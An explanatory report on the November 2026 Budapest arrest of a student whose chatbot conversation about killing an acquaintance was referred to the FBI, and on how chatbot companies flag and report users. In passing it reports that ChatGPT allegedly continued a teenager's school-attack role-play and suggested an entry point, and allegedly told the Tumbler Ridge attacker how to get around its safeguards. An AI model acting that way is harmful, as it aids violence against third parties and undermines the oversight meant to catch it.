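# The November 2026 Budapest arrest over a murder plan described to a chatbot

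## What happened in Budapest

On 12 November 2026, Hungarian police arrested a 22-year-old foreign student in her rented flat in Budapest on suspicion of preparing a homicide. A user they identified as her had described to an AI chatbot how she would kill a woman she knew. The company behind the chatbot had alerted the FBI, which alerted the Hungarian authorities. When questioned, the student said she had been drunk during the chat, did not remember it and did not intend to kill anyone.

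Police took her into custody (*őrizet*, a short detention that needs no court order) and sought her pre-trial detention (*letartóztatás*, a longer detention that only a court can order), but the prosecution decided to release her. Many headlines left out the release, and several reports mention it only in their last sentence. She is a suspect. No court has found that she planned anything, and by early December 2026 no outlet appears to have reported a charge.

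The case began with a referral, a report about a user that a company sends to police on its own initiative. Companies can make referrals because a chatbot normally runs on the operator's computers, where software can scan the messages and replies and staff can read them. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes an earlier case in Florida, in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported a man who had typed out a plan to kill his former girlfriend. He had already been sentenced to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring when the Budapest case began. According to a machine-written summary, OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an automated system had detected the threat. The Hungarian police have not named the company in the Budapest case, and OpenAI's role in the Florida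 case does not indicate which company it was.

### From the FBI's message to the arrest

Almost everything publicly known about the Budapest case comes from a single statement that the police published on their website, police.hu, on Friday 13 November. Ancsy (2026) reprinted it at length in *Chatbottal beszélte meg, hogy emberölést tervez* on the Hungarian news site Hír.ma. The account below is the police's own unless another source is named.

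On Sunday 8 November, the FBI's message reached the Transatlantic Operations Department of the NNI (*Nemzeti Nyomozó Iroda*, the National Bureau of Investigation), a detective unit within Hungary's Rapid Response Police. The FBI wrote that a user with some link to Hungary had made statements to a chatbot about violent acts against life. The FBI has no powers of arrest in Hungary, but its agents in offices abroad pass information to the local police and work alongside them. The department had already used this channel earlier in the year for a different kind of case. XpatLoop's *FBI in Hungary* (2026) describes a complaint that an American financial institution made through the FBI's Hungarian office about fraud with a client's credit card.

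NNI detectives and FBI agents stationed in Hungary then worked to identify the user. Police wrote that they were under time pressure because the chat indicated that the person was preparing to kill. They mention obtaining the content of the chat only after this, which suggests that the first message gave the gist and the conversation itself came later, but they gave no times and did not explain how they got it. According to their summary of the chat, the user planned to enter the woman's house through an open window, mutilate and kill her with a knife, and attack members of her family.

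Detectives traced the student using data from the AI application and the register of foreigners living in Hungary. Police did not specify the application data. It could have been an email address, a name on the account, a payment or a network address, and the risk of a mistaken identification depends on which they used. That risk matters somewhat less in this case because, according to police, the student did not deny having chatted and said she had been drunk at the time.

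Police also quickly identified the intended victim, which is probably the most important fact supporting their case. The chat contained enough information to lead them to a real person, so the user was not writing only about an invented or unidentified one. Police said they moved fast because they had identified the victim and found the statements unambiguous. But a drunken fantasy about an acquaintance could also include a real name or address, and police published nothing else that would help distinguish such a fantasy from a plan.

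Police arrested the student on Thursday 12 November, four days after the FBI's message. Detectives searched the flat and seized a mobile phone and a computer, and forensic investigators copied the data from both. The police listed no other seized items and did not mention a knife, notes, or any sign that the student had watched the woman's house or travelled towards it.

### The questioning and the release

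After the arrest, the NNI questioned the student on suspicion of preparation for homicide, which in Hungarian law covers certain acts done in order to commit the crime before any attempt begins. According to the police, she said that she was drunk when she chatted with the AI, did not remember it, and had no intention of killing anyone. The police did not quote her directly, and the written reports include no statement from a lawyer on her behalf.

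The NNI took her into custody and asked for her pre-trial detention. The prosecution decided to release her, so it seems no judge considered the request. Police did not explain the prosecution's decision or mention any conditions on her release.

444's *Elfogták a Budapesten élő külföldi nőt, aki mesterséges intelligenciával chatelt* (2026) was online shortly after eight on the morning of Friday, 13 November, and already contained the release. The arrest, the search, the questioning, the request for detention and the prosecution's refusal therefore all took place between some time on Thursday and early Friday morning. The prosecutors can hardly have had a thorough analysis of the phone and the computer by then.

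Portfolio's *Szólt az FBI, lecsaptak a magyar hatóságok* (2026) reported her release with the usual Hungarian phrase, that she may defend herself at liberty, which means that the case continues while she stays out of detention. The first authority to review the police request had the police summary of the plan available and did not think that she had to be locked up, but it did not find that the police were wrong about the chat.

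### One statement behind the reports

The many articles about the case agree mostly because they repeat the same police statement, so together they provide about as much evidence as one article would. The Hungarian news agency MTI condensed the statement, and Gondola's *Chatbottal beszélte meg, hogy emberölést tervez* (2026) and Infostart's *Jelzett az FBI az NNI-nek* (2026) carry nearly the same wording. Origo's *Egy chatbotnak árulta el, hogy gyilkolni akar a Budapesten élő nő* (2026) retells the same facts in a slightly different order. None of these three, nor 444, quotes the prosecution, the FBI, the chatbot company, the intended victim or anyone who knows the student.

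The differences between the articles seem to have arisen in the retelling. Teraz.sk's *V Budapešti zadržali ženu, ktorá komunikovala s četbotom o vražde*, a text by the Slovak news agency TASR, wrongly describes the intended victim as a man, with the user planning to attack a male acquaintance and enter *his* house. The police text has "the woman's house", and MTI specifies the house of a woman whom the suspect knew. The Hungarian word for an acquaintance, *ismerős*, does not reveal the person's sex, and Hungarian uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". A Slovak translator has to pick a gender, and this one apparently picked the masculine at the first "acquaintance" and kept to it. Accounts of a plan to kill a man, perhaps a boyfriend, probably derive from this translation.

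The accounts of her answer also differ, in ways that could mislead a reader about her defence. The police text says she does not remember "it", apparently the chat as a whole. MTI says she does not remember the details, which is a weaker claim because it implies she recalls having a conversation. The tense differs too. According to the police and MTI, she said she *has* no intention of killing anyone. Origo wrote that she *had had* no intention of killing anyone, and Portfolio that she had never intended to harm anyone at all. Hungarian keeps the original tense in reported speech, so the police and MTI versions concern her state of mind at the questioning, while the other two concern her state of mind at the time of the chat, on which the suspected offence depends. Only the record of the questioning could show which she said. The police wording is preferable because the other versions derive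 from it, but it is itself a paraphrase by the body that wanted her detained.

Some news reports also made the case sound more serious than the police did. Portfolio's headline referred to "the woman planning murder in Budapest", as if the plan were proven, and Portfolio changed the "violent" acts of the police text to "extremely violent" ones. RTL.hu's *Az FBI jelzése után kapták el a 22 éves nőt* (2026) was more careful, writing in its headline that the woman *may have* planned a murder and including her denial in its summary. But the summary omits her release, and the page is tagged "attempted homicide", a graver accusation than the one the police made, although by their account nobody attempted anything.

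The newsrooms are only partly to blame for this. The police statement opened with a woman "who planned to kill" an acquaintance and later called her the perpetrator. Its first paragraph mentions the custody and the request for detention, but her release comes only in the last line before the closing advice to the public. Editors usually shorten a text from the bottom, which would remove the fact most favourable to her. On the afternoon of 14 November, more than a day after her release had become public, Gondola still opened with the news that police had taken a woman into custody.

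### The warning to the public

The police ended their statement by warning that every message, comment and post leaves a digital trace, and that what people write online can have real consequences, including criminal ones. They said explicitly that what people write in conversations with chatbots and other AI applications may also have consequences. They added that people are as responsible for their words online as in real life, and should consider before sending a message whether they stand by its content and possible results.

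The police said they were drawing attention to this "again". They had announced a similar case two months earlier. Origo's *Elfogtak egy győri tinédzsert az FBI információi alapján, aki terrorakcióra készült* (2026) reports that an American company alerted the FBI to a user who had made statements about a terrorist attack to its chatbot. The FBI told the same department of the NNI, and police arrested a 16-year-old boy in the city of Győr on 15 September. He was suspected of a different offence, threatening to commit an act of terrorism, in which the threat itself is the crime. He too seems to have stayed out of detention, as 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026) cites the news site Telex as reporting that he was defending himself at liberty.

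In September the police had addressed parents in particular, writing that children as young as twelve can in some cases be held responsible for such acts and that these are not schoolboy pranks. In November they addressed everyone, and they treated a conversation with a chatbot much like a public comment. Many users probably do not see it that way, because a chatbot conversation looks private and has no human on the other side, whereas a person who posts a threat under a news article knows that strangers will read it. The warning does not explain how the police learn of such conversations, but the sentence about the company and the FBI, a few paragraphs earlier, does.

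The warning is also rather imprecise as a statement of law. It is about responsibility for words, which fits the Győr case, where the words were the suspected offence. In Budapest the police suspected the student of preparing a killing, and for that offence the words would have to be part of something more than talk.

Two announced cases in two months suggest that referrals from chatbot companies are becoming an ordinary source of work for the NNI. They don't show how many referrals arrive, because police choose which cases to publicise and have little reason to announce those that come to nothing.

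### What the police have not published

Some gaps in the public record are normal for an open investigation, and some protect the student or the woman she allegedly wrote about, but they still limit what outsiders can conclude.

- The police have not printed a single line of the messages. In the Győr case they released two short quotations from the boy's chat; here there is only their summary. They have not disclosed when the student wrote, in what language, or whether it was one evening or many. The date matters a good deal, since without it nobody can work out how long the company took to report her.
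- The chatbot's replies are missing altogether. It may have refused to continue, urged her to seek help, or gone along with the conversation as if it were a story. A plan that a user lays out unprompted is different evidence from one that took shape in answer to a program's questions.
- Nobody has reported a motive, or any history between the two women beyond the fact that they knew each other. Police have not disclosed where the intended victim lives or whether they warned her.
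- The student's nationality is unknown, as are her university and subject. Police wrote only that she is a foreigner who has studied in Hungary for years.
- It is unclear whether the search produced anything that supports the suspicion. Investigators copied the data from her devices, and neither the police nor any newspaper has reported what was in them. On 13 November that silence meant very little, because the copying had only just taken place.

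Gondola's article of 14 November is the latest known report on the case. As of early December, there were no known reports of an indictment, a closed investigation or a second request for detention.

The police devoted only one sentence to the company, saying that the firm that develops and operates the AI interface had informed the FBI. The report to the FBI suggests an American firm, as in the Győr case, but the police did not confirm this. They also did not say whether software or a person first noticed the conversation, or what persuaded the company that this user might really act.

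## How a chatbot company decides to report a user

Hungarian police have not named the company that reported the student, so outsiders cannot know which rules its staff applied to her conversation. This section describes the procedures of companies that publish them, mainly OpenAI. The company in the Budapest case may work differently, but its staff must also have had to judge whether she might actually hurt someone.

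A decision to report a user normally starts with a flag, an automatic signal that a conversation may break the company's rules or point to danger. Staff then review the conversation and may dismiss the flag as harmless or ban the account. The company decides separately whether to refer the user to the police, so it can ban someone for violent content without reporting them.

### From flag to referral at OpenAI

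*Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 April, is the fullest statement of the company's procedure. Software first checks what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in steps before answering and so can assess longer passages. OpenAI also uses blocklists of forbidden items and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. A newly written murder plan matches no known file, and words like "knife" and "window" are too common to block, so a classifier or a reasoning model would probably have to detect it.

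A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software may detect a worrying signal without correctly interpreting what the user meant. A novelist's murder scene and a real plan can contain the same sentences. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the user has. The user can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

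A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria. The post does not include these criteria, but they are presumably a fixed set of questions meant to help investigators reach similar answers about the same chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

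The company's staff cannot question the user or look for a weapon. They have only the text and the account's history, and they have to guess the rest. Police can find out more, which is an argument for referring doubtful cases. But a referral carries less information than it may seem to, because the company usually knows little about the person beyond a conversation that it thinks looks dangerous.

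OpenAI's wording has become firmer. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes the company's August 2025 rule, under which a small team reviewed such conversations and OpenAI "may refer" a case to police if reviewers saw an imminent danger to others. By April 2026, the company wrote that it does notify police. The 2025 rule excluded people who talked about harming themselves, because OpenAI considered conversations with ChatGPT particularly private. The April post also mentions police only for harm to others, and describes crisis lines and other support for users at risk of self-harm.

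OpenAI has also added measures that fall short of a referral. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that since July the company has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times. It planned to introduce these safeguards over the following weeks, so they may not have been running when the student wrote, even if OpenAI was the company in the Budapest case.

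### Anthropic's published policy

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar system for detecting misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, its Safeguards team enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence. The usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows the company to slow down, suspend or end a user's access, and to block or alter Claude's answers. It also provides for reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

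For threats of violence, the relevant texts mostly cover when Anthropic may release data. Anthropic states on its help pages that it does not disclose user information to governments, except in emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. This exception appears in an article on government requests, so it clearly covers emergency requests from the police. A referral, which the company initiates, seems to rest on broader terms. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing several reviews of the terms dated 8 July 2026, says they allow Anthropic to share data proactively on a "good faith belief" and without a court order. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* similarly interprets the privacy policy as allowing disclosure when Anthropic itself decides that safety requires it.

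These terms permit Anthropic to go to the police, whereas OpenAI has announced that it will do so once a case meets its standard. Anthropic's "good faith" test depends on what its staff honestly believe, which could rest on thin evidence, while OpenAI's standard depends on the danger itself. The difference may be small in practice, because each company judges its own cases and no outsider checks the decision before the company shares the data with police.

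### What "credible" and "imminent" require

OpenAI's standard combines two judgements, whether a danger is credible and whether it is imminent, and a danger can easily be one without the other. It is credible if the user seems to intend the act and to be capable of it, and imminent if the act would happen soon. OpenAI has not explained how it weighs particular signs, but some follow from the ordinary meaning of the words. A threat becomes more credible if the user identifies a real person, has a weapon within reach, mentions things done offline, or returns to the subject on several days. It becomes less credible if the user presents the exchange as a story. Signs of imminence include a date, the word "tonight", or a message from someone already on the way.

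A threat can be imminent without being credible, as when someone writes that he will kill a celebrity on another continent within the hour. Someone who has bought a gun and is waiting for the school year to start is a credible danger, but the danger may not become imminent for months.

Requiring a threat to be both credible and imminent keeps referrals rare and limits them to cases where waiting would be dangerous. It also fits the law, which lets companies hand over data without a court order mainly in emergencies. But the requirement works least well against people who are willing to wait. A company that sees a credible plan with no date has to decide whether to keep monitoring the account or ban it and lose the ability to monitor it.

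The decision is fairly easy when a user states a target, a means and a time. The target and the means matter mostly for judging whether the threat is credible, and the time for judging whether it is imminent. OpenAI seems to have relied heavily on these details until it loosened its criteria, a change that became public because of a school shooting in Canada.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

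O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to determine whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to police. They decided against a referral because they thought the case fell short of the standard. Based on what they could see at the time, O'Leary wrote, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

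More than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the reviewers may have been right, on the evidence of that account, that no attack was near in June. If so, the problem was requiring an attack to be near before reporting a user. A police visit in June might have led to help for her or to the removal of weapons, or it might have changed nothing.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name had become public. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which the software flags violent conversations. Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous users but also gives reviewers more harmless chats to read.

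O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of planned violence. Under the new protocol, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

That last statement came sixteen days after the shooting, when hardly any company would have claimed otherwise, and outsiders cannot test it. But it helps show how much the rule has changed, even though the words "credible" and "imminent" remain. In June 2025 the reviewers looked for credible and imminent *planning*, which a user has to reveal. Under the newer wording, a *potential risk* of such violence can be enough, and staff can infer a risk from the way someone writes about violence over several days. A conversation that failed the old test can therefore pass the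 new one. "Imminent" is probably also applied less strictly now, since it is hard to see how else an account banned seven months before the attack would qualify.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If nobody reviewed those accounts, a looser rule would have helped only with users the software flagged afterwards.

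### The dispute inside OpenAI

Several accounts suggest that some OpenAI employees wanted to report the user in 2025. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* retells a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that relied on people familiar with the matter. The user's descriptions of gun violence over several days alarmed employees, who thought they might signal real violence and argued for telling the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

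Families of the victims make similar allegations in court. According to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026), they say the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that safety staff urged a referral. The quoted phrase may be the name of a category that covers both talk of gun violence and plans for it, in which case the flag would not show that the software had found a plan.

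Later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles politics and public policy, overruled the recommendations, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis of the province's own lawsuit, stresses that all of that suit's claims are untested. Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the account, reviewed it, banned it and did not report it. The open questions are who made the final decision, how strongly others objected, and whether anything besides the user's privacy and the danger she posed influenced it.

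The *Journal*, as Mint retells it, also reports that staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to go through about ten cases and settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team, reportedly echoing chief executive Sam Altman, argued for more privacy. OpenAI has replied to such criticism that too many reports can also do harm, notably by distressing a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced.

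This is a serious argument, and most people who write violent things to a chatbot would probably agree with it. But Tumbler Ridge is an awkward case for it, because the user belonged to the group it is meant to protect. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes a judge who described her as having identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with mental health issues. A frightening visit from the police would have harmed such a user, but she may also have needed someone to come.

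Two other teenagers came up at the meeting. OpenAI had reported one, a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not report the other, a boy in Texas who asked the chatbot to role-play an attack on his school. He uploaded a map of the building, photos of classmates he imagined killing and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play for hours and suggested where to enter the school.

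The Texas conversation had a real target and an apparent weapon, and the strongest evidence that it was harmless was that the boy called it a fantasy. He has not committed any violence that employees know of. If the Tumbler Ridge account should obviously have gone to the police, it is hard to argue that his should not have, but if he never meant to act, reporting him would have been a false alarm. The case also shows that the chatbot's replies are a poor guide to what the company thinks, because ChatGPT went along with a conversation that later troubled the company's investigators.

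Altman apologised to the town in an open letter in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Outsiders may soon be able to judge that decision, because on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites an earlier report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, the logs may also show how well the detection software works when a user has learned to disguise her requests.

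### The Budapest chat under the old and new criteria

The police summary of the Budapest chat covers two of the three details in full. The target was a real woman, and the means was a knife. Every kitchen has a knife, so a reviewer would not need to ask whether the user could get one, as they would with a gun. The summary also mentions getting in through an open window, but it gives no date.

If the criteria required all three details, the decision would depend on whether the conversation included a time that police left out of their summary. The urgency police described does not show whether it did, because detectives would hurry after any message about preparing to kill, even one that did not mention a day. The summary alone would support a finding that the threat was credible, but not that it was imminent.

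The missing date would matter much less under OpenAI's present criteria. Such a plan against an identifiable person would very likely lead to a referral unless reviewers found a reason to discount it in the rest of the conversation. They might have discounted it if the user had presented it as fiction, or had described it only once, in an incoherent burst late at night. Misspellings and a late hour can suggest that a user was drunk, but reviewers could hardly dismiss a plan for that reason, because drunk people also hurt others.

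The conversation of the 16-year-old in Győr, as police presented it in September, was missing nearly the opposite details. 444 quotes a line in which he wrote that this would "soon" be a mass atrocity, and reports that he discussed suitable weapons with the chatbot. That gives a rough time and some thought about means, but the published account mentions attacks on groups and individuals without identifying them. A company reported him too, although neither published account contains a target, a means and a time together. This fits a flexible standard like OpenAI's better than a strict one, but the evidence is weak because police published only fragments of one conversation and a summary of the other.

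If the student's account is true, a looser rule hurts people like her. The old criteria required details that helped, however crudely, to separate plans from outbursts. Without that requirement, the decision depends more on how a reviewer who has never met the user interprets her tone.

### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed in its 30 October post that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. According to the *Journal*, the company was referring about 15 to 30 cases a year in the summer of 2025.

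The two figures may not count exactly the same things, and the older one comes from unnamed sources. But the difference is so large that it must mostly reflect a change in what OpenAI does. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users early in 2026, so user growth can explain only a small part of it. The looser criteria are the obvious cause, though better detection, more reviewers and a greater fear of missing the next attacker may also have contributed.

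Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI disclosed little beyond the total. The company did not break the referrals down by country or agency, or separate threats against particular people from wider plots. It also did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge, or how many conversations they came from. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the number of referrals is too high or too low.

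OpenAI did write that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian justice ministry. The man was released with an electronic bracelet on 13 August after 54 days in detention. His detention must have begun around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started, and he is not one of the 200.

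His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says its reviewers read flagged messages in context because the words alone can mislead. If the lawyer is right, the Brazilian investigators lacked part of that context.

OpenAI has also answered questions about its referrals at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. The inquiry's second phase began on 8 July 2026. Its subjects include how the authorities identify and manage people fixated on violence and how the internet influences them (TG Chambers, *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins*, 2026).

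Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, gave evidence. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, the inquiry heard that the 200 referrals specifically concerned credible and imminent attack planning. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and the same article puts the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the wrong month, so its exact wording may be unreliable. "Attack planning" is also narrower than anything Rijo found in the October post, and a cyberstalking case does not fit it well. The phrase may be a loose summary of OpenAI's standard.

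Fishman repeated that in 2025 the company had not identified credible and imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge case. He added that experts in the legal team make these judgement calls, and that the process had improved since the attack. His account fits the *Journal*'s description of a legal department with a strong say. It fits less well with the lawsuits' claim that the global affairs team blocked the report, though both could be true if the lawyers normally decide and others can intervene. His description of the normal process does not establish what happened in this case.

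Another witness, Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, warned the inquiry about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computer and strip of their safety training. No company receives conversations with these models, so no company can flag them, whatever its criteria. If more people learn that companies report users, some of the more careful planners may switch to these models. Impulsive or drunk people would then make up a larger share of those reported.

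OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, the period in which both Hungarian cases reached the police. Rijo notes that OpenAI has committed to anonymised examples and "relevant data" but not to any particular figures, such as referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found signs of a real plan, but OpenAI could publish it only if the police told the company how its cases turned out.

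## How a chat reaches police in another country

A chatbot company can give user data to the police in three ways. It can send the data unasked, as part of a referral. It can answer an emergency request, in which police ask for data without a court order because someone may die or be seriously hurt. Or it can comply with a legal order, such as a subpoena or a search warrant. The Budapest case began with a referral, but an emergency request or a legal order may have followed, because Hungarian detectives seem to have received the conversation itself only after the FBI's first message.

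In a referral, the company chooses whom to report and which messages to send. With an emergency request or a legal order, the police already suspect someone and must explain to the company or a court why they want the data.

### Requests that start with the police

Since 1 January, OpenAI has applied a written policy to police requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026). American police need at least a subpoena for "non-content" data, such as a user's name, email address or payment details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the text of chats. An officer who makes an emergency request must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for a legal order, and show how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, but it can withhold that notice if giving it would create danger.

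The number of requests has grown quickly. OpenAI reported 71 requests of all kinds for the second half of 2024 and 309 for the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (name, email, payments) | 57 (43) | 224 (146) | 620 |
| Content (chats, files) | 13 (10) | 75 (62) | 146 |
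| Emergency | 1 (1) | 10 (1) | 28 |

The figures in brackets show how many requests resulted in OpenAI disclosing data. For 2026, the page lists only the number of requests received. The table leaves out US national security demands, which the company is allowed to report only in wide ranges.

An officer who tells OpenAI that a life is at risk may not get the chat. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to most legal orders from police, but to only one of ten emergency requests. It did not explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. It may have been unable to find some of the accounts, and in other cases the officer may not have shown that the danger was real.

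These figures count only requests that government agencies sent to the company, so they exclude the more than 200 referrals that OpenAI made between July and September 2026. That is about 67 referrals a month, compared with fewer than five emergency requests a month in the first half of the year. OpenAI therefore probably now contacts the police about possible emergencies far more often than they contact OpenAI. If OpenAI ran the chatbot in the Budapest case, these figures would include the student only if the FBI or the Hungarian police then sent OpenAI a request.

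OpenAI could publish the number of referrals in the same way. It already does this for another kind of report it makes on its own initiative, listing 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026.

### The American rule on emergencies

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, forbids companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public to disclose what their users wrote. It also restricts what they may tell the government about their customers. The exceptions are in section 2702 of title 18, printed in the United States Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). Paragraph (b)(8) is the emergency exception for the contents of communications, which here means the chat. Paragraph (c)(4) is the matching exception for records, such as a name or a login address. Both have the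 same elements:

- The company must believe in good faith that there is an emergency, so an honest mistake does not make the disclosure unlawful. Earlier versions required the company to believe it "reasonably", which an outsider could check against the facts. Congress dropped that word in 2002 for contents and in 2006 for records.
- The emergency must involve danger of death or serious physical injury to any person. Damage to property does not count. The person in danger can be the user, or someone abroad like the woman in the Hungarian case.
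- The emergency must require disclosure without delay, so that waiting for a court order would itself be risky. The earlier versions also demanded an *immediate* danger. The present text does not, which leaves companies a little more room than OpenAI's own standard of a credible and imminent risk.
- The exception covers only material that relates to the emergency. It does not open the user's whole history.
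- The company *may* disclose. A company that reads a murder plan and does nothing does not break this law.

The recipient must be a "governmental entity", which the act defines as an American federal, state or local body. This is probably why a report about someone in Budapest goes to the FBI first. On the usual reading, the emergency exception would not cover an American company that sent the text of a chat straight to the Hungarian police. The company could share a name or an email address more freely, because the act lets companies give such records to anyone who is not a governmental entity.

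The act also requires the Attorney General to report each year to two committees of Congress on how many accounts the Justice Department received contents from under the emergency exception. The report must also summarise why companies disclosed the data in cases that closed without charges. The count should include referrals made to the FBI under this exception, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department. These reports could help show how often referrals lead to no prosecution, although a case closed without charges in the United States might involve someone later convicted abroad.

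Whether the act covers chatbot companies is unsettled. It applies to two kinds of business that existed in 1986: electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Chatbot companies may fit neither category, because their users aren't messaging another person and the companies do more with a chat than store it.

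In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the act applies. For more than twenty years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end there too. A federal agent who applied for a warrant against OpenAI also cited the act. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession by the government but admits that the agent may have copied a template.

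Other lawyers are slightly less sure. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that members of a 2026 panel agreed that the act probably covers many chatbots, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the act's definitions are outdated. Someone arguing against coverage could point to the ban's terms for remote computing services, which protect contents only if the company holds them solely to provide storage or processing and may not access them for other services. A company that also trains its models on users' chats might not meet those conditions.

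In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chat histories. In June, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a case about phone location data. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) write that the ruling never mentions AI but weakens the government's argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. This affects what police can demand but does little to stop a company from volunteering a report.

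The dispute over whether the act applies has a limited effect on referrals. If it applies, its emergency exception permits the report. If it does not, neither does its ban on disclosure, and the company can report users on weaker grounds, subject to its own terms and other privacy laws. The uncertainty is therefore mainly a problem for users, who would have less protection without the act.

### The FBI's channel into Hungary

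The FBI and the NNI, which together traced the student, have long cooperated. Boczán (2022), in *Szövetségi ügynökök Magyarországon*, describes a joint FBI–NNI unit that he led. The two countries set it up in 2000 to fight Russian-speaking organised crime. According to Boczán, it is the only unit in the world in which FBI agents and local detectives share an office and work cases together every day. In 2022 it belonged to the NNI's violent crime department. Its relation to the Transatlantic Operations Department, which received the November tip, is unclear, so the rules he describes may not all have applied in the Budapest case.

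Under those rules, FBI agents cannot search Hungarian registers. Their Hungarian colleagues run the searches and may share the results only for a stated purpose. If the same rules apply to the Transatlantic Operations Department, Hungarian detectives made the decisive match between the application's data and the register of foreign residents. A network address alone is unlikely to have led them to an entry in that register, so the data probably included a name or something that led to one.

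The FBI agents also serve as deputy legal attachés at the American embassy, and the unit coordinates requests from Hungarian police to American internet and app companies. An agent in Budapest who needs more data about a user can therefore request it through an established process.

This channel carried tips about social media before chatbot companies began to use it. In January 2025 a 15-year-old in Győr wrote about an attack on minorities to someone on a social media platform, who noticed the statements. The FBI became involved, and an FBI representative was present when Hungarian officers searched the house, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian teenager arrested for alleged mass attack plot with FBI assistance*. The teenager denied the accusations and appealed the court's decision to detain him.

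Two weeks later the FBI alerted the Transatlantic Operations Department itself. Economx's *Iskolai mészárlást előzött meg a rendőrség, igaz az FBI fülese kellett hozzá* reports that a teenager in Vas county announced a massacre at his school in an English-language post on the evening of 15 February 2025. Police arrested him the next evening and found fifteen bladed weapons and three airsoft rifles, which he said belonged to his brother. He admitted writing the post but said he had only wanted attention. Like the student later arrested in Budapest, he was suspected of preparation for homicide but not kept in detention.

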